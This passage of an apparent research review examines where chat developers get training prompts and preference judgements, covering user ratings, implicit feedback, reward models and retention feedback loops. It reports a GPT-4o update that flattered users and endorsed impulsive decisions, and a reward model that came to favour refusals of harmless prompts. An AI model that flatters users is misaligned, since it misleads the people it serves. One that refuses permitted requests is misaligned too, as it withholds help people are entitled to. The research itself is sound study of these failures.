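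| Wang and colleagues | Users', volunteers', crowdworkers' and annotators' | Reward model | No | No | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Users' and model-written | Preference | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Users' and model-written | Preference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues | Users' and model-written | Imitation | Yes | Yes | Not needed |

The row for Ouyang and colleagues refers to their supervised baseline. "Not needed" means training did not use preference judgements, though every experiment needed some way to score the finished models.

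None of these experiments isolates the effect of choosing annotators' or users' prompts for preference training. Those that kept the source of answers and the judge the same compared users' prompts with prompts written by language models, while those that included annotators or crowdworkers also changed the answers. Evidence that users' prompts beat Magpie's, or lose to CoT-Self-Instruct's, doesn't show how they would compare with prompts from a paid writer who has a good brief.

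Public data would be enough for a first version of the missing experiment. OpenAssistant and Anthropic's helpfulness data could supply authored prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat could supply users' prompts. An experimenter could draw 10,000 prompts from each source, generate new answers with one current model and give them all to the same judges. The test would need to be larger than those above. If the two trained models were compared directly and one truly won 53% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 2,200 test prompts from each source.

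The experimenter would also have to decide whether to match the two sets by subject, length and language. Unmatched sets would show what a developer gains or loses by switching from one source to the other, and matched sets would show how much of that difference remains when the prompts are alike in those three respects. A developer who can change its annotators' instructions needs both results, because rewriting those instructions may be the cheapest way to improve its prompts.

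## Who should judge the answers to a user's prompt?

A developer that takes its prompts from users can pay annotators to judge the answers or rely on the users to do it. Annotators can follow detailed rules, but they have to guess what a stranger wanted. Users know what they wanted, but they may click carelessly, try to provoke the model or reward flattery.

### Guessing what a stranger wanted

Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labellers to do their best to infer what the customer wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Under the guidelines, a helpful answer addressed the question the customer meant to ask, even if they had worded it badly. Labellers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts.

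That figure leaves out prompts that a labeller misread without noticing. In one sample prompt, a customer asks for ten science fiction books to read next. A labeller can check that the books exist and are science fiction, but not whether the customer has already read them. Ouyang and colleagues also stopped asking labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, because judging this required too much speculation about how customers would use the answer.

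Agreement between labellers can't show whether they understood what the user wanted, because two people who misread a prompt in the same way will agree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. This suggests that one labeller could stand in for another fairly well. How well a labeller could stand in for a customer is unknown, because customers never judged the answers.

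An experiment in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* suggests that a judge who sees only the prompt can miss much of what the user wanted. The researchers took prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M where the user had been unhappy with the first answer. GPT-4o mini wrote two new answers to each, one from the prompt alone and one using the old answer and the user's complaint as well. A reward model given only the original prompt preferred the answer informed by the complaint 19% of the time, compared with 48% when it was also given the complaint.

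Some of the answers written after a complaint may have read oddly as replies to the first message, and a human judge might have guessed the user's wishes better than the reward model did. Still, the result suggests that an easy improvement would be to show annotators the user's next message when there is one, though more than half of WildChat conversations have no second user message.

### How consistent users are

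Users' judgements of answers to their own prompts are noisy too. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 paid participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on facts about the participant. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This figure was 74% where they had first called the answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

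Automated judges matched the participants' choices less closely. A language model that saw the question, both answers and relevant facts about the person predicted clear preferences with 59.6% accuracy, and conventional reward models averaged 58.8%. Both kinds of judge chose the personalised answers much more often than the participants did. Under ordinary instructions to use personal facts where relevant, participants preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the other answer in 41.9%.

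Knowing a lot about a user is therefore a poor substitute for asking them. But the researchers chose pairs in which the personal facts made a large difference, so automated judges would probably do better on ordinary questions. The study did not test human annotators.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Meta had users judge answers on a large scale in August 2022, when it opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues analysed 227,637 of the conversations and used them to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x.

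About 30% of participants are described as adversarial or toxic. This rough estimate is based on counting a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of 26% of conversations.

To check users' ratings, the researchers had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample and took the majority view. These are the shares of the chatbot's replies that crowdworkers rated good:

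| User's reaction | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Crowdworkers were only seven percentage points more likely to rate a reply good if the user had given it a thumbs-up, but between 12 and 44 points less likely if the user had given it a thumbs-down. Even in adversarial conversations, they rated liked replies good more often than unrated ones, so hostile users' ratings contained some information. Crowdworkers also approved of more than half of the replies that users had called nonsensical. This disagreement may be partly due to careless users and partly due to crowdworkers who missed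 what the user was talking about.

The researchers then trained reward models to predict whether a message was good. One trained on users' ratings was right 80.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.0% when they dropped users whose ratings often contradicted the model's predictions. Training on crowdworkers' judgements gave 88.8%, although there were only about a quarter as many judgements as user ratings, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%.

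This test favoured the crowdworkers because crowdworkers had also supplied the correct answers, and the researchers tested only on messages where all three of them agreed. In a later experiment, the researchers used reward models to label the chatbot's old replies as good or bad, then trained a smaller BlenderBot on the labels. Its replies were rated good 89.5% of the time when the labels came from a reward model trained on users' ratings, and 90.4% when they came from one also trained on crowdworkers' judgements and safety data. The starting model scored 83.3%. The second reward model did the scoring, so its one-point lead means little.

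### Clicks on side-by-side answers

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks the user to pick one, which produces a preference comparison. A developer can catch careless annotators by including questions with known answers, but it can't put test questions into a user's conversation. *Users as Annotators* proposes taking the two answers from different models, one of which is usually better. Careful users should choose the better model's answer more often than careless ones.

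Let μ be the probability that A's answer is better, and η a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for a perfect judge. The probability that the user chooses A is then

P(A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

If a fully attentive user's probability of choosing answer A, μ, is 0.74, that user chooses A about 37 times in 50 comparisons, while a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 chooses it about 27 times. The algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among users, uses that estimate to infer each user's attentiveness, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. The developer then trains only on clicks from the more attentive users.

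The researchers tested this on 400 simulated users, who each made 50 comparisons. Attentive choices came from a reward model, and careless ones were random. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model by one to six percentage points in the four main tests. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then chose answer A equally often.

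Real users differ in taste as well as care, and a developer can't separate the two from clicks alone. A fully attentive user who prefers A's answers on 60% of prompts will choose A 60% of the time. A user with an attentiveness of 0.2 for whom A is always better will also choose A 60% of the time, since 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The experiments avoid this problem by assuming that μ is known and the same for everyone. In practice, the researchers suggest, engineers or language experts could estimate it by judging a few dozen pairs. Someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would then look careless, and the developer would discard their clicks. Grouping similar users would help, but all of these methods need many comparisons from each user.

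### Judgements in the user's next message

Users also react in words, and developers can use these reactions as implicit feedback without interrupting anyone. How common such feedback is depends on the definition. *WildReward* reports that 18% of follow-up messages in a WildChat sample expressed approval or criticism. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also counts messages that refine an earlier request, and its figures imply about 38% for WildChat. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* includes rephrased requests and requests for missing information, and reports feedback in the user's second message in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations read by hand.

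*WildReward* used the narrowest definition and built a reward model from it. It started with English and Chinese conversations and removed those that needed images, web searches or outside documents. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, then classified 10,000 follow-ups and found no explicit feedback in 82%, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. In a manual check of 200 of these follow-ups, about 86% of the ones without explicit feedback were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

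For the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b sorted reactions into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. The developers then relabelled a neutral reaction as positive if the user had praised a reply to a similar message within two turns, which added about 12,310 positive examples. They also had gpt-oss-120b look for complaints about justified refusals, and corrected 572 labels. Dropping the remaining neutral reactions left 186,000 examples.

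The 12,310 added examples increased the number of positive ones by 29%, to roughly 55,000, or three in ten of the final dataset. In the first sample, only about one in 18 reactions with explicit feedback was positive, so most of the increase must come from the looser category of positive engagement. Under its instructions, gpt-oss-120b could also label answers by their quality when a reaction was unclear, marking good ones as positive and poor ones as rejected. Some labels may therefore reflect the classifier's assessment rather than the user's.

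A user in an ordinary chat reacts to one answer, so there are no pairs for the Bradley–Terry formula. The developers instead used ordinal regression, which learns to predict ordered categories without assuming that they are evenly spaced. With the four remaining levels numbered from 1 to 4, the model estimates the probability that the reaction y to an answer is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Training minimises

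L = −Σₖ [1(y > k) log P(y > k) + (1 − 1(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k))], for k = 1, 2, 3,

where 1(y > k) is 1 if the reaction was above level k and 0 otherwise. The answer's score is 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3), which is the expected level. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Scores for answers to different prompts are on the same scale, unlike Bradley–Terry scores.

The developers compared their 8-billion-parameter model with eight conventional reward models:

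| Test | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

The WildReward model led on two tests and trailed on five. It did best on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore length and style. Its developers think this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. It trailed slightly on PPE's test of human preferences, even though it had learned from what people said to a chatbot.

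Llama 3.1 8B also answered prompts from a public instruction collection during training, and the developers used the model trained on users' reactions to choose between its answers. Llama's score on Arena Hard rose from 55.7 to 63.5, compared with 57.7 when they used ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. Developers can therefore learn from users' reactions without training the policy on those users' prompts.

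At each dataset size, reward models did better on RM-Bench when their training data came from ten times as many users. Jin and colleagues similarly found that data from 1,268 users gave better results than about the same amount of data from 10 users. People with different tastes also send different prompts, so it is unclear whether the variety of judgements or of prompts mattered more.

The 572 corrected labels make up only 0.3% of the dataset, but including them raised the rate at which a smaller version of the model chose a proper refusal over a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. They also made the model favour refusals too often, so its accuracy on harmless prompts that deserved a normal answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

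The developers also tested how well the model predicted other WildChat users' reactions, and it did much better than conventional reward models. But before the test, two of the developers read the complaints and removed any that seemed to reflect personal preference rather than a fault in the answer. The test therefore measures agreement with complaints that an outsider would find reasonable, and leaves out tastes that only the user could have known about.

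### What users' complaints can teach

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gives reasons for caution about relying on users' feedback in conversations. When GPT-4o mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback that researchers had found by hand. Praise was also a poor guide to good behaviour. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and users were encouraging it to continue. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were no more common among those that drew complaints, so most complaints were about something else.

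The researchers then tested whether a complaint's content could help to train a better model. If someone asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the y-axis, a model could learn to include the label the first time. GPT-4o mini wrote new answers to WildChat prompts, either with or without the user's complaint in view, and the researchers fine-tuned two small models on them:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
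|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same prompts, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench's short, hand-written questions, but clearly worse results than ignoring the complaints on WildBench's longer requests from users. With LMSYS prompts, results were mixed on MT-Bench and again worse on WildBench. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows the requests less closely. An answer that suits one user's later request may also be wrong for another user who sends the same prompt.

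Jin and colleagues used users' complaints to make preference comparisons. They had Llama 3.1 8B revise its answer in light of the user's next message, then treated the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The training data also included a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from their past conversations. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether the trained model's answers would suit particular WildChat users better than ChatGPT's original answers. The win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%.

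Much of that gain did not depend on the complaints, since the win rate still reached 46.3% when Llama wrote its new answers without being given the old answer or the complaint. Filtering mattered more, and users' complaints were useful mainly after a reward model had filtered the revisions Llama based on them. Using all the revisions raised the win rate by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points when the reward model removed poor examples and the trained model was also given a summary of the user's tastes.

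The users were also complaining about answers written by ChatGPT. To avoid training on those answers, the researchers had Llama rewrite the assistant's side of every conversation, so each complaint now followed an answer the user had never seen. Like InstructGPT's labellers, the ten people who checked o3's verdicts were judging on behalf of strangers.

### Rewarding approval

Some mistakes please the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured whether judges favour answers that agree with them. A language model found prompts in which the user made a claim, decided whether the claim was valid, and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

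| Claim in the prompt | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena visitors | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, Arena visitors did not favour agreement more than Anthropic's crowdworkers did, and much of the preference for agreement was in cases where the user was right. But when visitors were wrong about a moral or personal matter, they strongly preferred answers that took their side. In the same situation, Community Alignment's annotators, who were recruited in five countries for a study of differing values, slightly preferred answers that did not.

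The crowdworkers also judged replies to their own messages, but they did it as a job. A visitor describing a real quarrel has more reason to want support. The three datasets also differ in their answers and instructions, so the comparison can't show that personal involvement caused the gap. It suggests that developers should be most wary of users' judgements in disputes where the user has something at stake. An outside judge is more useful there than on a request for a shorter email, where the user is the best authority.

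OpenAI learned about this risk in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

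A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores one point above a flattering one on the main signal, but two points below it on users' ratings. If ratings have 10% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. If they have 40%, it trails by 0.2, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI did not publish its weights, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have contributed, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed on their own.

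Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. In a small trial, users seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and went with the users' response. The trial was not an independent check on the ratings, because both measured whether people liked the answers.

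In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when users in a trial like the model.

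## What happens when a model's own users supply the next prompts?

Users affect a model through their prompts as well as their ratings, and the model in turn affects which prompts they send. Imagine a chatbot that is good at English and poor at Swahili. Some Swahili speakers stop using it. Others stop asking it for anything difficult in Swahili, such as a letter to a landlord. Others learn which wordings work, or switch to English. All these reactions keep the requests the chatbot handled worst out of the next log, so a model trained on that log gets little practice at them.

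### Shares and retention

The simplest model of this loop includes only people leaving. A group's next share of users is proportional to its present share times its retention:

sₖ′ = rₖsₖ / Σⱼ rⱼsⱼ,

where sₖ is group k's present share and rₖ is the fraction of the group that stays for another round. If everyone sends the same number of prompts, these are also the groups' shares of the log.

Suppose groups A and B start at 80% and 20%. In each round, 90% of A and 60% of B stay, and nobody new arrives:

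| Round | A's share | B's share | Share of all users who will stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 20.0% | 84.0% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 87.9% |

Overall retention rises even though the product has not improved for either group. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) describes the same effect for accuracy, which can rise overall because a badly served group shrinks and so counts for less in the average.

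Much smaller gaps in retention also add up. If 90% of A and 88% of B stay each month, B's share falls from 20% to 16% in a year.

Annotator-written prompts can restore B's weight in training, but they don't bring back the users who left. If annotators write a fifth of the dataset for B after the third round and the rest comes from the log, B makes up 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.069, or 25.5%, of the dataset.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) adds newcomers to the model. If bₖ people join group k each round, the group's size settles at bₖ / (1 − rₖ). With eight newcomers to A and two to B per round, A settles at 80 users and B at 5. B then makes up only 5.9% of users, although it supplies 20% of newcomers.

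### When quality depends on share

Retention was fixed in these examples. If a smaller share of the data also makes the model worse for B, the decline speeds up. For example, if each group's retention is 0.5 plus half its share, the rates start at the same 0.9 and 0.6, but B's share now falls to 14.3%, 9.3% and 5.6%. Under this rule, two equal groups would each keep 75% of their users and remain equal. But if chance reduced one group's share to 49%, it would fall to 48.7% a round later and keep shrinking.

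Hashimoto and colleagues found this kind of instability in a simulation. Each of two groups began with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 per round, and the share of a group's users who stayed equalled the model's accuracy for that group. At first, retraining produced a model that served both groups well. Then random variation left one group with slightly fewer examples, and retraining made the model better for the larger group and worse for the smaller one. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

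Whether a balance lasts depends on how much the groups' needs conflict and how readily people leave. In another of their examples, one group's ideal answer is −1 and the other's is 1, and the model must give everyone the same answer. The loss is the squared distance from the ideal, and the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss). An answer of 0 treats both groups equally, but the conflict between them is 4, above the threshold of about 3.4 for these users, so any small disturbance eventually makes the groups unequal. The only other equilibria are the two groups' ideal answers.

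A chat model can write code for one person and a poem for another, so losing the users who ask for poems need not make it much worse at poetry. The risk is probably greatest where people send similar prompts but want different answers, such as brief or detailed ones. It is also high where a small group's requests have little in common with anyone else's, such as requests in a language few other users write.

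To base the simulation on people's reactions, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African-American English from 10% to 90%. They had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers use one of the systems to copy out tweets in either that dialect or standard American English, then rate it and say whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate many rounds of users leaving and the system being retrained. The workers only reported their intentions about a short paid task, in a dialect the researchers had assigned, and the study did not observe real users leaving.

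Hashimoto and colleagues address this by giving extra weight to the examples on which the model does worst, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. For the African-American English tweets, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly lower figures for the other dialect. Chat logs are a harder case because spam and hostile prompts can also have high losses. The researchers acknowledge that such examples can easily resemble a minority group.

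### Where retraining settles

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models like this, whose use changes the data that developers later collect. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss on example z. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

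θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining on the data its deployment produces gives the same model. A chatbot that serves group A well and group B badly could be stable in this sense. Nearly all its users would belong to group A, and it might already be the best model for their prompts. A developer who looked only at the log, or at tests made from it, would see no reason to change anything.

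Retraining converges to a stable point if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough. If a change in the parameters moves the data by at most ε times as much, the loss has curvature of at least γ, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most β, then retraining converges when ε is less than γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With ε = 0.1, β = 4 and γ = 1, the distance falls by at least 60% per round. Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, it switches back and forth forever if the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts more than one half and 1 when it predicts less.

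A stable model is not necessarily the best one. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin's chance of landing heads rises with the forecast. With a bias of 0.2 and a forecast effect of 0.25, their formulas give a stable forecast of 77%. The coin then lands heads 77% of the time, and the average squared error is 0.179. A forecast of 90% would raise the chance of heads to 80% and reduce the error to 0.170, even though the forecast would be too high.

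Minimising this kind of error would be a poor goal for a chat developer. The error counts only prompts sent to the deployed model, so a chatbot could score very well if it drove away everyone with difficult requests.

The theorem does not apply directly to chatbots. Large neural networks lack the curvature it requires, and Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data depend only on the current model. But someone who stopped using a chatbot in 2024 may never learn that the 2026 version is better. The log then continues to reflect the old model's faults after the developer has fixed them.

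### Who stays with a chatbot

Most evidence about chatbots comes from people who kept using them. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a conversation that Claude itself judged successful. The gap was about three points within the same narrow tasks, and about four after also adjusting for model, type of use and country.

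This gap may exist because people with poor results left, because people learn to use Claude better, or because early adopters were more skilled from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that its data leave out anyone who signed up a year earlier and then stopped using Claude.

Microsoft's Copilot data help separate these explanations because Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual users for up to six months. The most active users had higher task completion than the least active, by 19 points for summaries and 15 for translation. The most active users already behaved differently early on, and completion rose by only 0–2% over a typical user's time with the product. This counts against learning as the main explanation and fits the view that people who got what they wanted kept coming back. But the least active users may have had less need for a chatbot. The completion labels are also unreliable,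 since two people who checked a sample agreed on only 62% of conversations.

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 7,955 WildChat users and found that those who varied their wording more in their first few sessions stayed longer. The study did not measure whether these users had received better answers, so the link between bad answers and leaving a chatbot is plausible but inferred.

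### Requests that people give up on

Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference often rated two answers to a multilingual prompt as about equally good, but they more often had a clear favourite for general, science and coding prompts. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT and date from a time when models were weaker, especially outside English. Wang and colleagues suspected that the people who wrote them expected little of the models and kept their requests simple, so that different models' answers now differ little in quality.

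The researchers also suggest that the multilingual annotators, who came from a different company, may have been more cautious in their judgements. The coding prompts came from the same early ChatGPT users and still produced clear preferences, so the age of the prompts can't be the whole explanation. Having both companies' annotators judge the same prompts would help settle the question.

Copilot users in every activity group narrowed their requests, with the number of different purposes and subjects falling by roughly 10% to 30% between the first and last quarters of their active days. In WildChat, however, users with low or moderate activity tried more kinds of task over time. These counts don't show whether Copilot users dropped the tasks that had gone badly, since they may have tried many things out of curiosity and kept the few they needed.

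People keep giving a model some tasks that it often fails. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so Claude's logs still contain difficult requests that it often gets wrong. In the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the range of topics people asked about grew over three years. ChatGPT improved greatly over that period, which may have encouraged them to try more. But the study covered only committed users, not people who had tried ChatGPT and quickly given up.

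### Wording that suits the model

The best evidence that a model changes people's prompts comes from a randomised experiment with image generators. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to make at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture, without telling them whether they were using DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3. Those with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the gap grew with each attempt. They were also more likely to refine an earlier prompt than to start again.

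The researchers then ran each group's prompts on both models. These are the changes in similarity to the target picture, compared with DALL-E 2 running its own users' prompts:

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

About half of the improvement came from the better model and half from people adapting their prompts to it. The longer prompts made no significant difference on DALL-E 2, which could not use the extra detail. When GPT-4 silently rewrote people's prompts for DALL-E 3, the advantage over DALL-E 2 shrank by 58%, partly because the rewrites added details people had not asked for.

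A developer who compares an old and a new model on the old model's logs may therefore underrate the new one. In this experiment, such a comparison would have shown only half of the gain. The effect could be larger or smaller for chat, since Jahani and colleagues observed a single session in which participants had a clear target and could win a bonus for matching it closely.

In chat, habit may matter as much as adaptation. In the WildChat data, people steadily made new kinds of request, but the number of ways they worded them soon levelled off. The curves that Zhu and colleagues fitted to their data imply that after 20 sessions a person has made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of wording. People who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions did so in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Different users did not settle on the same wording,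 which they might have done if they had all been learning what worked best.

Changing models can disrupt these habits. When 246 WildChat users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first requests to GPT-4 differed more from their recent requests than those recent requests differed from one another. These users chose when to switch, so they may have been ready to experiment anyway. Zhu and colleagues also cite the backlash when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, as some users found their usual ways of prompting worked less well. Existing users can therefore find a new model disappointing partly because they learned to write prompts for an older one.

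Across all WildChat users, wording became less varied after a new version of GPT-4 arrived. *Show or Tell?*, an earlier study by Zhu and colleagues, found that wording also became less varied in requests to a version of GPT-3.5 that had not changed. People may carry habits from one model to another, or the new version may have attracted different users. Either way, a change in the prompts one model receives may not be a reaction to that model.

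Over a longer period, requests have become less explicit. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were less polite and more fragmentary, and the largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving it implied. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that people have learned how much a chatbot can infer. Someone might now paste an error message without asking for an explanation. The two samples probably came from mostly different people, so newcomers could account for some of the change.

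### Newcomers and harder requests

The effect of new users joining can easily outweigh the effect of others leaving. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, partly because new sign-ups brought more casual users. The ten most common work tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations. Personal use made up 38% of conversations for people who had joined a year earlier and 44% for the newest users. If sign-ups had stopped, Claude's logged conversations would probably have shifted towards professional work.

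Newcomers also drove most of the change on Copilot. Messages from individual users became 6% to 10% more complex over time, while the increases across all users were about three times as large. More complex research requests rose from 12.7% to 19.2% of tasks in six months. A small group can also grow quickly, as speakers of languages other than English did on Chatbot Arena.

Users send harder requests to better models, even within one product. Paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, the most capable class of Claude models in that study, for 55% of computing and mathematics tasks and 45% of educational ones. They were also more likely to choose it for tasks from better-paid jobs. The log of a smaller model therefore contains fewer hard requests than the product as a whole receives. If a developer trained the next small model only on that log, it would get less training on hard requests, even if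 no customer had left.

These studies cover separate parts of the loop. Developers do train on users' conversations, and people do change their prompts when models change. The idea that a chatbot then gets worse for the people whose prompts have disappeared is an inference from simulations. In Shuster and colleagues' fantasy game, which came closest to a full cycle, retraining on players' lines made players slightly more likely to continue on average, but that average could hide a group that became less likely to stay.

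### Detecting the loop

A developer with account records can group new users by what they ask for in their first month, then check how many are still active three months later. Because this tracks people rather than prompts, prompts from newcomers can't hide the loss of earlier users. Small differences take many users to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% and 88% retention, a developer would need about 3,800 people in each group.

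A falling share of conversations is weak evidence by itself that users are unhappy. Coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations over the same three months, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Coding moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code, so its decline in chat did not mean that programmers were unhappy. Developers therefore need to count users across all their products and compare the same time of year in different years.

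A developer can survey people who left to distinguish those who were disappointed from those who only needed help with one task, such as a wedding speech. However, the most disappointed people may not reply, and respondents may not remember what went wrong. If the developer still has the old prompts and is allowed to use them, it can check whether respondents differ from people who did not reply by comparing the two groups' prompts.

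Records of abandoned tasks can be more specific. The developer looks for failed requests and checks whether the same people ever ask for that kind of help again, comparing them with people who made similar requests and got good answers. Automatic labels can misidentify failed requests. In WildChat, many of the conversations that Hicke and Tomlinson's classifier labeled incomplete had no concrete task, such as those where the user typed only "Hi". The log also omits requests that people never typed because they expected them to fail, so the developer has to ask users what they wanted help with but didn't try.

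Another check is a fixed set of prompts written by or collected from people who don't use the product. The set stays the same when users leave, so the developer can run every new version on it and report the results separately for each group. If scores rise on the log but fall on the outside Swahili prompts, the developer has found a problem that the log didn't show. However, Jahani and colleagues' results suggest that prompts written for older models may understate how much a new one has improved, so the developer should also collect new prompts from the same kinds of people at regular intervals.

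None of these checks shows that bad answers caused the missing prompts. To test this, a developer could give a better Swahili model to a randomly chosen half of its Swahili-speaking users and half of those who had recently left, and tell them about it. The developer could then compare the two halves over the next few months to see whether the better model led more people to stay or come back, and whether it led them to ask for more than single words.

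## How should the two sources be mixed?

Most developers use both sources, because logs leave out people whom a product serves badly and annotators' prompts leave out much of what users want. A new product starts with annotators' prompts because it has nothing else, and adds logged ones as users arrive. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, and Airbnb used fewer synthetic queries per real one as its traffic grew. The early prompts can stay useful once a product has users. In the fantasy game, the most accurate model was trained on both players' and crowdworkers' lines.

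### Logs as the base, with gaps filled

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training chat models, starts from public datasets and adds model-written prompts for skills those datasets cover poorly. Its developers took 100,000 prompts from WildChat for general chat. To fill the gaps, they gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary people, drawn from a collection of about 250,000, and asked it to write a maths problem, a coding problem or a request with a checkable condition to suit each person. The descriptions were meant to keep the model from repeating the same few problems.

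Only the requests with checkable conditions helped in preference training. The maths and coding prompts did not improve maths and coding scores and slightly lowered the average score. So a shortage of one kind of prompt is not always a reason to add comparisons of that kind.

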